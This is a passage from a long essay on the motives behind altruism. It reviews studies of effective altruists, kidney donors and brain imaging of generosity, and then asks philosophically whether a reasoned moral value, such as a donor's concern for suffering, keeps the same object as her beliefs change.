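| Believing that concern should extend to distant people | All three groups | Effective altruists |
| Believing that effectiveness matters in helping | None | Effective altruists, organ donors |
| Choosing an effective charity over an ineffective one | Effective altruists, organ donors | Effective altruists, organ donors |
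| Share of income donated | Controls | None |
| Time spent volunteering | None | None |

The first, third and fourth rows concern opinions, and the last two rows depend on what people said about themselves. The choices about money and charities come closest to observed behaviour.

Reasoning seems to have more to do with where people give than with how much. In a further analysis, effective altruists and controls who scored higher on reasoning reported giving a smaller share of their income. Among effective altruists, higher scorers also volunteered less. Law and colleagues suggest that good reasoners may think harder about what else they could do with the money. Empathy was never associated with significantly less altruism in that analysis. This pattern fits Hume's view that reason alone does not motivate action, though it does not show that reasoning never moves anyone.

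The researchers also checked whether the importance of empathy depended on how people scored on reasoning. Empathy mattered more for those with lower reasoning scores when effective altruists chose between charities and when organ donors judged other people's choices, as if one could make up for the other. The pattern was reversed for the effective altruists' donations and for the controls' belief in extending concern to distant people, where empathy mattered more for those with higher reasoning scores.

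Among the controls, better reasoners cared more about doing the most good if they had high empathy, but less if they had low empathy. This is close to what we would expect if reasoning serves whatever concerns a person already has. But the researchers called these analyses exploratory. They tested 21 combinations and found five significant results, when about one would be expected by chance. The result would deserve more confidence if another group replicated it with new participants.

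### What these people were like before

The study cannot show whether reasoning or empathy made anyone altruistic. The researchers recruited effective altruists through the movement's online forum, Singer's account on X and a discussion channel run by Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. People who enjoy hard thinking may be drawn to such a forum, and they might have been generous without it. People who accepted the arguments, gave for a year and then lost interest probably didn't see the invitation.

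The organ donors came from a network kept by a laboratory that studies them, and hospitals screen potential donors before accepting them. This screening alone could produce a group with few psychopathic traits. With only 65 donors, the study could also easily have missed moderate relationships between their scores and their altruism.

Self-report is another difficulty. Effective altruists know that their movement admires large donations to effective charities, so they may overstate how much they give, and they can tell which charity they are expected to choose. The kidney donors may think of themselves as caring because they donated, and describe their feelings accordingly. If so, their altruism would explain their empathy scores, rather than the other way round.

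The same participants answered questions about their moral values for *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025). Both groups of altruists extended moral concern to a wider range of beings than the controls did, and agreed more strongly that we should help impartially, wherever it does most good. Effective altruists were also more willing than the others to accept harming a few people to benefit many. The groups did not differ in how much they valued care and avoiding harm. The controls seem to have agreed with the altruists that suffering is bad, but disagreed about whose suffering counts.

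In all three groups, people who put more weight on loyalty to family tended to be less impartial and less concerned with effectiveness, but people who valued loyalty to their group tended to be more impartial and more concerned with effectiveness. Perhaps some of them had a very large group in mind. That would fit Singer's picture of an expanding circle, but the questionnaire cannot show whether their circle grew because of an argument or had always been large.

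### Keeping a promise to give

A person who pledges a tenth of her income for life makes a prediction about her own values, which we could test by seeing whether she keeps giving. Some students in the second meat experiment made a similar but much smaller promise, to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Of the 248 who said in the later questionnaire that they had made this promise, 189 (about three in four) said they had kept it. Nobody checked, and some may have been too embarrassed to admit breaking it.

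For longer pledges, the people who answer a survey after ten years are likely to be the ones who still give. Bank records would also cover the people who don't answer, but a payment can continue after the donor has stopped caring. Ana's goes out automatically on the first of every month until she cancels it. We would learn more from whether she gives the charity a new card number when her old card expires.

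## Whether brain studies can tell impulse from reasoned value

Suppose researchers scanned Ana's brain twice, once while she watched a stranger fall off his bicycle and once while she set up a donation. The scans would differ even if her motive were the same both times, because she would be hearing a cry of pain in one case and typing numbers into a form in the other.

A better comparison keeps the act the same and varies the motive. A brain measure would also have to track what sustains each motive, and a difference between groups in a region's activity isn't enough to show that. For example, finding a flaw in her friend's argument should make Ana give less if the argument sustains her giving, but not if sympathy does.

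Most of the relevant studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen to estimate which parts of the brain are more active. The most relevant ones compare two motives for the same generous choice, but neither is a reasoned value like Ana's.

### Empathy and gratitude

In 2016 Grit Hein and colleagues in Zurich gave people one of two reasons to be generous. Eighteen participants watched a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, receive painful shocks. Another sixteen had a partner who gave up money to spare them shocks. In a brain scanner, all the participants then chose repeatedly between an option that paid them more and one that paid someone else more. The other person was sometimes this partner and sometimes a neutral one who had given them neither reason to be generous.

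Both experiences made people more generous to the partner by about the same amount. The same brain regions were active in both cases, including the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which respond both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain, and the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards.

Hein's group then used dynamic causal modelling, which takes a diagram of possible connections between brain regions and uses changes in activity over time to estimate how strongly each region drives the others. This gave seven numbers for each person, four for connections between the three regions and three for signals reaching them from elsewhere. The researchers subtracted the corresponding values for choices about the neutral partner. A computer program trained only on the other participants' data then predicted which experience each person had had, with 50% accuracy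 expected by chance.

| What the program used | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Increase in generous choices | 41% |
| Amount of activity in the three regions | 55% |
| All seven network measures | 68% |
| The three most informative network measures | 77% |

In Scientific American's *What's Your Real Motive for Being Altruistic?*, Hein says the differences are robust enough to classify the motive. With 34 people, 68% accuracy means about 23 correct guesses, compared with 17 expected by chance. The 77% figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best number of measures after seeing how accurate each number was.

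The program also had an easier task than identifying motives. It distinguished between two experiences people had just had, which differed in several ways. One connection, from the insula to the striatum, was strong after a partner's kindness and slightly negative after a partner's pain. Among people whose partner had been kind, this connection was stronger in those who liked the partner more, so the program may have been detecting fondness.

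The results also don't show what the people in the empathy group ultimately wanted. Those who felt worse while watching the shocks were more generous afterwards, but some may have felt sympathy and others what Batson calls personal distress, and the program would have grouped them together.

The study does hint at what unprompted generosity is like. When people gave to the neutral partner, their brain network resembled the one for empathy more than the one for gratitude, as we would expect if people have a standing concern for others that is similar to sympathy. However, a study this small could easily miss a real difference between two networks.

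### Adding a reward and taking it away

Vassil Iotzov and colleagues gave women a selfish reason to help on top of a sympathetic one. In one condition, the women watched a partner in pain and then divided points between themselves and her. In the other, they also knew they would get a bonus if they chose generously most of the time. The bonus made them more generous. Its effect on activity in the insula was greatest in women who scored low on empathy.

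In *The bright and dark sides of egoism*, Weiß, Iotzov and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the scans of 31 participants. Generous choices made without the bonus came with more activity in the insula and cingulate cortex, while those made with it came with more activity in the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. This roughly agrees with Windmann and Hein, who give these regions specific roles in empathetic and strategic altruism in *Altruism from the Perspective of the Social Neurosciences*.

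The temporoparietal junction is a strange region to find here, though, because researchers have linked it to overcoming selfish impulses, and a woman who earns money by being generous has less selfishness to overcome. They have also linked it to working out what other people think. Perhaps the women with a bonus had to keep track of more things. The threshold for counting a region as active was also lenient, because it did not fully correct for the many places in the brain where a difference could appear by chance. Weiß and colleagues say the evidence for separate networks is not yet conclusive.

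Iotzov's group added a support for generosity, but we would learn more from removing one. Kou Murayama and colleagues did that in 2010 with a game in which people tried to stop a stopwatch within a twentieth of a second of the five-second mark. One group earned money for success and then played again without pay. While the pay lasted, their striatum was more active than that of a group who had never expected money, but it was less active once the pay ended. Brain scans can therefore detect the loss of a support, at least in a game. If Ana had given only for her friend's respect, we might expect a similar drop once that respect was no longer available.

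### Taxes, gifts and a common measure of value

Economists distinguish being pleased that a good cause gets money, whoever provides it, from enjoying being the one who gives, which they call a "warm glow". Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, tried to separate the two. They gave each of 19 women $100 and scanned her brain while money moved between her account and a local food bank. Half the transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and she could accept or reject the rest.

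Some of the compulsory transfers gave money only to the woman and others only to the food bank, and very similar parts of the ventral striatum responded to both. These responses also predicted what the women did when they had a choice. The ten women who responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own agreed to costly gifts 58% of the time, while the other nine agreed 31% of the time. The women also got a warm glow from giving, since reward areas were more active during voluntary transfers even after the researchers allowed for the difference in payoffs.

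The compulsory transfers are the more useful part of the study because a woman can't congratulate herself on a gift she did not choose to make. If her brain still responds as it does to a reward, she probably likes the fact that hungry people will get food. This is some evidence against the idea that Ana gives only to feel good about herself. But the scan can't show whether she wants the pleasure itself or whether it only accompanies the wanting, as it does with Barry and his father.

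It also doesn't show how she came to care. One woman might respond strongly to the food bank's gain because she has always felt sorry for hungry people, and another because she read Singer's article and agreed with it.

In 2010 Todd Hare and colleagues found a similar difficulty at a stage closer to the choice, when they scanned people deciding how much to give to various charities. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the middle of the forehead, rose with the value people placed on a donation. Much the same region tracks the value of food and other ordinary rewards. In the study, the region seemed to combine signals from the anterior insula and from a part of the temporal lobe that helps people understand others.

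If the brain puts very different things on a common scale before choosing, then activity at this stage reflects an option's total value but not what contributed to it. To find where Ana's motive came from, researchers would do better to look at the signals that feed into the total. Anita Tusche and colleagues did this in a 2016 study that also used donations to charity. They linked the insula to how much people shared others' feelings, and the temporoparietal junction to how well they took others' perspectives. This is the nearest imaging research has come to separating feeling from thought as motives for giving. But con artists are often good at taking other people's perspectives, and Ana can understand exactly how a sick child sees things without accepting any argument that she ought to help.

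### What the studies show when combined

Combining studies can make up for small samples. *A comparative fMRI meta-analysis of altruistic and strategic decisions to give* (Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn, 2019) combined 36 studies with 1,150 participants. Giving counted as strategic if the giver might gain something by it, such as a favour in return or a better reputation, and as altruistic if the giver could expect only inner satisfaction. Both kinds activated reward areas. Altruistic giving produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex than strategic giving did.

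This is decent evidence that the prospect of gain makes a difference in the brain. It doesn't help us tell Ana's motives apart, because the label "altruistic" covers nearly all the motives we want to distinguish. Someone who gives purely for the inner satisfaction is a psychological egoist, but she would count as altruistic here. Weiß and colleagues point out that the category also included giving out of empathy and giving to comply with social norms, so Ana's sympathy for the cyclist and her sense that she ought to donate would have been grouped together. Altruistic giving and giving with a prospect of gain were also studied largely with different tasks, and a person who has to guess how a partner will respond is doing extra mental work whatever her motive.

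Orui, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, reviewed 45 studies from before 2025, 32 of which used fMRI. They used a strict definition of altruism, which required an aim to benefit someone else and usually some cost to the helper, but still found a broad network that includes the insula, the striatum, the temporoparietal junction and much of the prefrontal cortex. They note that many of these markers also appear in other social and emotional tasks, that the effects are typically modest, and that most samples were small and came from rich Western countries.

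None of the 45 tasks they list has people accept a moral argument and then find a flaw in it. Little has changed in newer work. *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin* reports activity in the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex during donation decisions, compared with a control task. The same activity would probably appear whether pity or a reasoned argument had persuaded people.

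### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Laboratory choices about a few dollars are very different from deciding to undergo surgery for someone else, so Kristen Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues scanned 25 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 27 similar people who had not. Jarrett (2018) reports in *Super altruists (who've donated a kidney to a stranger)* that participants sometimes felt painful pressure on a thumb and sometimes watched live video of a person they had just met apparently feeling the same pain.

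The donors' brains responded to their own pain much as the controls' did. But the donors' responses to their own pain and to the stranger's pain overlapped more, including in the left anterior insula. The donors did not rate themselves as more empathic than the controls did, so the scans showed a difference that the questionnaires did not. They did say they felt closer to the stranger, and this closeness seemed to account for part of the overlap. Cialdini's group had measured a similar feeling of oneness.

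Shawn Rhoads, Abigail Marsh and colleagues later scanned donors while they made generous or selfish choices. Most people give up less for others who are more distant from them. According to Georgetown University's *The Neuroscience Behind Superhuman Acts of Generosity*, activity in the donors' anterior cingulate cortex, amygdala and other regions reflected how much they valued others' welfare, and differed less between close and distant people. Rhoads and Marsh conclude that the donors simply care more about strangers, whereas earlier researchers had suggested that people help strangers by suppressing an urge to be selfish.

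They may be right, but a person can come to value strangers' welfare either by feeling for them or by deciding that they count. The brain activity reflects how much a donor values their welfare, not how she came to value it. One donor, Harold Mintz, lost his father when he was young and kept meeting people who needed transplants. When he called a donation service, he asked whether someone would die if he didn't give his kidney that week. His story involves a lot of feeling, but his question is also one Ana's friend might have asked.

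The donors had also already had surgery when they were scanned. They may have given a kidney because strangers' pain affected them unusually strongly. Or their responses may have changed over years of thinking about a stranger's illness and, in some cases, getting to know the recipient. Researchers could find out which by scanning volunteers before surgery and again several years later. The Georgetown group tried to make ordinary people more generous with an online course in loving-kindness meditation, but it didn't work.

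### Patients who know what they ought to do

Brain damage can show what happens when part of the system is missing, which a scan of a healthy person cannot. The best-known case is a patient called EVR, a successful accountant with a family. At 35 he had a tumour removed, and the operation damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost his savings in a doubtful business venture, could not keep a job, and divorced twice. He sometimes spent hours deciding where to eat.

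In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio gave him problems about social situations and moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people. He could list ways to handle an awkward situation and predict how each would turn out. Damasio reports that after one such session the man said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Adina Roskies used patients like EVR to argue against motive internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least a little motivated to do it. This view would help to explain how Ana's friend could make her want to give just by convincing her. Roskies argued that the patients still make ordinary moral judgements, since they understand moral words and give normal answers, but that these judgements don't motivate them, so judgement does not guarantee motivation. Her evidence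 was partly how they live and partly how their skin reacts. Most people's palms sweat slightly when they see something emotionally powerful, such as a picture of a disaster. In 1990 Damasio and colleagues had found that patients with this damage showed little of this reaction, although a loud noise made them sweat normally.

Her critics questioned each part of this. Michael Cholbi suggested that the patients might not really believe the moral claims they make. Roskies replied that the patients learned morality in the normal way before they were injured, and that the damage spares the parts of the brain that store such knowledge. It seems arbitrary to deny that they have moral beliefs only because they don't act on them, since the dispute is about whether someone can hold a moral belief without acting on it.

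Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine had a better objection, which was that EVR answered questions about what somebody in a story should do, whereas internalism is about a person's judgement of what *she* should do now. EVR's remark suggests that he had trouble reaching that kind of judgement. Kennett and Fine also point out that skin responses are a doubtful measure of motivation, and that the patients' responses improved when they had to describe the pictures aloud. EVR's troubles were also not especially moral, since he failed to look after his money as well as his marriages.

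Internalists can also adopt a weaker claim, which Michael Smith defends, that moral judgements motivate people to the extent that they are practically rational. On this view, EVR is not a counterexample, because brain damage has made him less practically rational. But it then becomes difficult to say what would count as a counterexample.

Later studies make it less clear that the patients' moral thinking is intact. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues asked six of them about dilemmas such as smothering a baby whose crying would give away a group in hiding. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of causing the harm. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. These two lied and stole, and unlike EVR, their moral reasoning was immature. So the region may help people learn moral values in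 childhood, even if someone who has already learned them can still recite them without it.

When Ian Krajbich and colleagues had six of the patients play games for money in 2009, they also gave away less than healthy people did and were less trustworthy.

If a reasoned value could work independently of the brain's emotional systems, we might expect someone with this damage to go on helping out of duty, like Kant's man without sympathy. The patients don't seem to do this, which suggests that moral reasons need this region to affect what people do. But this doesn't show that Ana's reasons only direct a desire she already had. As Hare's results suggest, the region may compute the value of every motive, including those that began with an argument. Damage to it would then impair motives whether they began with an argument or a desire.

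### From an active region to a motive

Many conclusions about motives start from a region, recall what else it does, and infer that the person must be doing that. The psychologist Russell Poldrack calls this reverse inference. How much it is worth depends on how often the region is active when the motive is absent:

P(motive | activity) = P(activity | motive) × P(motive) / P(activity)

In 2006 Poldrack calculated how strongly activity in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, indicates that someone is using language. In a database of imaging results, the area was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and about 8% of those that didn't. If we start with a 50% chance that someone is using language, activity in Broca's area should raise it to about 69%. Activity in the insula is weaker evidence for any one mental process, because the insula responds to many things,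 including pain, disgust, uncertainty and the person's own heartbeat. Suppose it were active in 50% of gifts made from sympathy and 40% of gifts made because of an argument. Seeing it active would then raise the probability of sympathy only from 50% to 56%.

Hein's group avoided some of this by training their program on people whose recent experience they knew, then testing it on others. This method is much better, but the program still needs examples of each motive to learn from, and nobody has supplied examples of reasoned values.

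Small samples make the other results hard to trust. A study of 34 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.46 or more, and most correlations between brain measures and personality are probably smaller than that. Researchers would need about 194 people to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only large estimates reach statistical significance.

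Perhaps larger studies would find that impulses and reasoned values use the same circuits, since natural selection didn't provide a separate organ for reasoned conclusions. Reading is only a few thousand years old, yet it activates nearly the same patch of visual cortex in almost everyone who learns to read, so finding a moral response in the same place in everybody would not show that it was innate. In 2013 Helen Weng and colleagues found that people who had practised compassion for two weeks spent nearly twice as much to help the victim of an unfair deal as people who had practised managing their own emotions. The increase was associated with changes in how a prefrontal region worked with a part of the striatum that also responds to money and food. If ten years of donating have taught Ana's brain to value children's recovery, through something like the stored value in the simple learning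 model, her reasoned value might now look much like an impulse on a scan.

### The missing experiment

Researchers have weakened people's feelings to see whether they still help. In 2022 Helena Hartmann and colleagues gave 45 people a fake painkiller, which can dull a person's response to other people's pain as well as their own. This group put less physical effort into sparing someone else pain than 45 people who had not received it. We still lack an experiment that weakens people's reason for helping without changing their feelings.

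The researchers have to undermine a belief that supports the aim itself. If they told Ana that the bed nets don't work, she would stop paying for them however she had come to care about the children. An argument about compensation would supply the right kind of belief. Suppose that children in some town have a treatable illness, and that newspapers have blamed waste from a factory that makes goods for the participants' country.

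1. The researchers randomly assign several hundred people who have never heard of the town to one of two groups. The picture group watches short films about the sick children. The argument group reads, without any pictures, that people who bought the factory's goods owe the children treatment.
2. Everyone has regular chances to pay for treatment with real money.
3. In the scanner, participants choose between keeping money and paying for treatment. A child's face appears on half the trials.
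4. The participants learn that the factory did not cause the illness. The children are just as ill as before, and the treatment works just as well. Some people get an irrelevant piece of news instead, to show how much giving changes anyway.
5. They make the same choices in the scanner again, with the same faces.

Half of each group would get the news after a week, and the other half after a year of chances to give. Because the researchers create the motives, they would not have to worry, as Law and colleagues did, about what the groups were like beforehand. The three main views predict different changes in giving:

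| View | Argument group, news after a week | Argument group, news after a year | Picture group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning directs a concern people already have | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Reasoning supplies the aim | Large fall | Large fall, unless something else now supports it | Little change |
| A means can become an end | Large fall | Small fall | Little change |

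On the last of these views, people in the argument group at first help the children only to pay a debt, and some come to care about the children over the months. The researchers could test whether endorsement adds a second support by asking some of the picture group to think about whether they approve of their sympathy, and then giving them the fake painkiller. This would be a rough version of the removals that separated the four effects of Ana's approval.

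A large fall in giving would show that a belief had sustained it and that pity for a child's face was not enough. It would not refute Hume, because his followers could say that people had wanted to pay their debts all along.

All three views predict that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex will follow people's choices, so that measure can't distinguish between them. The response to the faces is more informative. If a woman's insula responds to a sick child as strongly as ever but she has stopped paying for treatment, she probably still has the feeling, and it was not what had kept her giving. The best test would be whether scans taken before the news predict who will stop giving after it. If they predict this better than the participants' own answers about why they give, then brain imaging can detect something about what a motive depends on. Otherwise, researchers can ask people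 about their motives, which costs less than scanning them.

As with Batson's students, the researchers would still not know whether the picture group's sympathy was evolved or learned. They would also need a real town where the first reports blamed a factory and later ones cleared it, because lying to several hundred people about sick children for a year would be hard to justify.

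## Whether an altruistic value keeps the same object as its holder learns and reflects

Ana's donation records can show that she still cares about something after ten years, but not that she cares about the same thing. One evening she reads about experiments in which researchers injected acid into the lips of trout. The trout rubbed their lips on the gravel and took hours to start eating again, and morphine reduced the rubbing. Some scientists still doubt that fish feel anything, but Ana is now convinced that they suffer. She moves a third of her monthly donation to a group that wants fish farms to stun fish before slaughter.

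Ana's value may have changed to include fish as well as people. Or she may have cared about the same thing all along and only learned that it is found in fish too. If only her beliefs changed, the Ana of ten years ago should be glad of the correction. If her value changed, the earlier Ana could complain that a third of the money she pledged is going to something she never cared about.

### Three descriptions of what Ana valued

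Ten years ago, Ana may have valued the well-being of everyone on a list: children, adults and, because she grew up with one, dogs. Learning that trout suffer does not put them on the list, because suffering isn't a criterion for being on it. If she now cares about trout for their own sake, her value has changed. She could also have believed all the research and still cared only about people and dogs, without being inconsistent.

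She may instead have valued the relief of suffering wherever it occurs. This aim covered trout before she had thought about them, just as someone who wants to repay all her debts wants to repay the one she has forgotten. Only her beliefs changed. Helping trout is now what Schmidtz calls a constitutive end, because relieving their suffering is itself a way of relieving suffering.

Or she may have wanted to do whatever is right. In that case the research alone would not be enough. She would also have to accept a moral claim, such as that we ought to prevent suffering when we can do so without giving up much, whatever kind of animal is suffering. Her value would stay the same, but one of her new beliefs would be a moral one.

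Ana's past behaviour fits all three descriptions. Until she read about trout, every being she thought could suffer was on her list, and she believed it was right to help them. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about arithmetic. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all her answers fit both the ordinary rule for addition and a rule on which any sum involving a number of 57 or more equals 5. Ana's bank statements likewise can't show whether her rule was "relieve suffering" or "relieve suffering in people and dogs".

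It would help to know what she would have done if someone had shown her the research ten years ago. But showing it to her might have changed what she cared about, just as ten evenings of opera can give a man a love of it that he didn't have before. The broader description is more plausible if the facts alone would have been enough, without a campaign, new friends or months of persuasion.

### Words that keep their referents

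In philosophy, the referent of a word or thought is what it is about. In lectures in 1970, Kripke argued that a name can keep its referent even when the people using the name are badly mistaken about it. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved a famous theorem. If he had stolen the proof from a man called Schmidt, these people would still be talking about Gödel when they used his name, because their use of it goes back, speaker by speaker, to the people who named him.

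Väyrynen recounts in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Hilary Putnam made a similar point about "water" in 1975. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. People there call it "water" and use the word as we do. But even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry, their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, because those are the substances each community has been dealing with.

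Ana learned the word "suffering" from cases such as her own toothaches and other children's tears. If the word works like "water", it refers to whatever those cases have in common, and trout either have that or they don't, whatever anyone thinks. Kripke thought that pain differs from water in that a liquid could look and taste like water without being water, but anything that feels like pain *is* pain. If he was right, Ana needs to know whether anything feels bad to a trout. Dissection may not tell her that, and the fact that trout, unlike children, have no neocortex doesn't settle it.

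These theories explain how the word "suffering" can keep its referent while people's beliefs about suffering change. They do not show that suffering was the object of Ana's concern all along. The word could keep the same referent even if her concern moved from children to suffering in general.

Another possibility is that Ana's concern was vague about animals she had never considered, so it neither included nor excluded trout until she thought about them. The word "fish" may have been vague in the same way. When people stopped calling whales fish, they may have made the word more precise rather than discovered that earlier speakers were wrong.

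### Whether moral words work like "water"

If Ana wanted to do whatever is right, the object of her value depended on what "right" refers to. In 1988 Richard Boyd argued that moral words get their referents much as "water" does. On his account, a word refers to a property, roughly, if causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. People who defended slavery could therefore have been talking about the same goodness as we are. Self-interest and other biases distorted their beliefs about it, and later reasoning brought people closer to the truth.

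If Boyd is right, a wish to do good can keep the same object through many changes of opinion. Whether that object includes the welfare of trout is less clear. Boyd thought that goodness consists of things that satisfy important *human* needs and tend to support one another. Unless we extend his account to other animals, the suffering of trout would matter only through its connection with human needs.

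Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to Boyd with a story called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose people on Earth call an act good because of how much happiness it produces. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "good" to praise, criticise and decide what to do, but they call an act good because they could will that everyone act in the same way. An Earthling says it would be good to kill an innocent person to save many others, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says it would not. On Boyd's theory, their words seem to refer to different properties, so they could both be right and would not be disagreeing. But they do seem to disagree, in a way that people talking about H₂O and XYZ do not.

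Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, connect this with an older complaint by J. L. Mackie. Moral facts are supposed to depend on other facts, so that two acts can't differ in rightness without differing in some other respect. Horgan and Timmons argue that any such dependence needs an explanation. If "right" referred to a natural property as "water" refers to H₂O, that would explain it, but Moral Twin Earth is a reason to doubt that it does.

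They take the argument to support noncognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes or commitments instead of describing facts. If this view is correct, "whatever is right" does not pick out a property for Ana to track. When she changes her mind about trout, she still uses the word "right" in the same way, to settle what to do.

Väyrynen replies that critics have overlooked Boyd's requirement that a community's word refers to goodness only if its members are at least fairly good at finding out about goodness. Suppose that both communities keep reasoning without bias. If they come to agree, they were very probably talking about the same property all along, which is what Horgan and Timmons think we should say. If they never agree, they must differ in how they use the word, in how accurate their beliefs were to begin with, or in how reliable their methods are. Väyrynen argues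 that once we imagine any of these differences in detail, it is no longer clear that they are talking about the same property.

This is convincing if the two communities come to agree, but less so if they don't. Ana could argue for a lifetime with a woman from Moral Twin Earth who thinks that trout have no claims on anybody because they can't follow rules. The two would still vote differently on a law about fish farms, and it would be odd to tell them that they had never disagreed. Some philosophers think people can disagree about what to do without referring to the same property. If they're right, the intuition that the two women disagree doesn't show that their words share a referent. Jorn Sonderholm tried to discredit the intuition itself in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons reply to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

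If Väyrynen is correct, what Ana meant by "right" ten years ago depends partly on where unbiased reasoning would have led her and the people around her. So she can't find out what she meant just by remembering what she thought.

### Whether values follow our dispositions

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), David Lewis holds roughly that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, in his sense, is to want to want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, the ideal conditions are those of "full imaginative acquaintance", in which a person imagines as completely as possible what the thing would be like.

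Suppose that ten years ago, Ana would have wanted to care about a trout suffocating on ice if she had fully imagined it. On Lewis's theory, sparing trout from suffocation was already a value for her then, and the research only brought her closer to seeing this. But nobody knows how accurately a human can imagine a trout's experience. Lewis also thought it might be impossible to imagine several values properly at once. Ana might want to care about the trout when she pictures it, and about the fish farmer's children when she pictures them, without ever being in a good position to compare the two.

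Ana's brother might imagine the trout just as vividly and not mind. In *What Would Lewis Do?*, Nolan (2021) notes that who counts as "we" depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and that at the extreme a person speaks only for himself. Sparing trout could then be a value for Ana but not for her brother. Lewis was not especially enthusiastic about impartial concern, and called a universal ethics "a betrayal of our particular affections".

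Dispositions can also change. Suppose there were a drug that would leave Ana unmoved by trout, however vividly she imagined them. We could define her values by the dispositions she has now, or let them follow whatever dispositions she comes to have. Lewis denied that his theory implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admitted that it "comes too close for comfort". The two ways of defining Ana's values have these results:

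| Change in Ana | Her present dispositions set the standard | The standard follows her dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| She fully imagines the trout for the first time and wants to care | She has discovered a value she already had | She has discovered a value she already had |
| The drug leaves her unmoved however fully she imagines them | Sparing trout is still a value | Sparing trout is no longer a value |
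| Years among campaigners change how she responds to imagining them fully | She has moved away from her values | Her values have moved with her |

If the standard changes with Ana's dispositions, she could solve the problem of fish farming by taking a pill, which is absurd. Fixing the standard by her present dispositions avoids this, but it seems to treat moral growth as a departure from her values. It might not do so if her present dispositions include reflective endorsement of some ways of changing. For example, she may want facts and good arguments to change her, but not drugs or flattery. Her years among campaigners would then count as growth only if the campaigners' arguments changed her, rather than their company.

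Michael Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, thinks that appealing to our actual attitudes does not make them less arbitrary. A Berliner who would not want to live in Leningrad is not making a mistake, and it would be absurd for people in Leningrad to disapprove of him. Similarly, Ana dislikes the idea of becoming indifferent to trout, but if she took the drug, she might dislike her old sentimentality just as much. If each attitude rests only on the dispositions she has at the time, neither is a mistake.

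Smith's remedy is to look for principles of reason that would lead everyone to the same concern. His example is a "principle of limited altruism": if you can relieve a person's pain, doing so is desirable, other things being equal. For Smith, an act is right if you would want to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid principles of this kind. If there are such principles, Ana could take the drug without changing what is right. Smith does not claim to have shown that there are any. If there are none, he thinks that either our judgements that acts are right are strictly speaking false, or we need to revise our idea of rightness. His principle is stated only for persons, so Ana would need a further argument to apply it to trout.

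In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) questions whether Lewis has captured what we ordinarily mean by "value". Lewis claimed that values cannot differ from what we are disposed to value. But someone can care a lot about keeping her house spotless and still doubt that this has much value. Svavarsdóttir also asks what we want when we wonder whether something has value. If we wanted only the answer, we would welcome an oracle who supplied it. But we might not, just as someone on the first page of a thriller doesn't want to hear who the murderer is. An oracle could tell Ana that she would care about trout if she imagined them fully, but she would still have to imagine them before she cared.

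The Moral Twin Earth argument may also count against theories like Lewis's. Sean Holland extended it to accounts that define moral properties by people's responses, because on those accounts a community with different responses would be talking about different properties. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* argues that his extension depends on his choice of an account that defines moral value *directly* by people's responses.

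### What an impulse is about

All these theories concern values that Ana can put into words. Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory also applies to impulses. It explains what a mental state is about by the history of the mechanism that produced it. For example, a frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves past, including a pellet that an experimenter flicks. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so Millikan thinks that the state behind the snap represents food and that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

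On her view, the object of a desire is the result the desire has the function of bringing about. She also thinks some simple states describe and direct at the same time, as a hen's food call shows her chicks where the food is and gets them to come. Ana's impulse may be a single state of this kind, which both registers that someone is hurt and sends her towards him.

The object of Ana's impulse to help is hard to identify. The impulse may have spread because the hurt people her ancestors helped were usually relatives or future partners. If relatives and partners are its object, it misfires when she runs to the cyclist, a stranger, as the frog's snap misfires at a pellet. Its object is more plausibly the recovery of whoever is hurt, including the cyclist, because the impulse could help relatives or partners only by getting someone out of trouble. But critics have long complained, fairly, that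 theories of this kind give no way to tell which of several effects is the object.

Millikan argues that a mechanism can give functions to new states. A chameleon's skin can have the function of matching a background that no chameleon has ever sat on, because the mechanism that colours it evolved to match whatever background is there. Similarly, people evolved a general ability to form desires using concepts they have learned. Ana's reasoned value can therefore have a function even though none of her ancestors campaigned for the stunning of trout, and a desire she forms with the concept of suffering can be about suffering anywhere.

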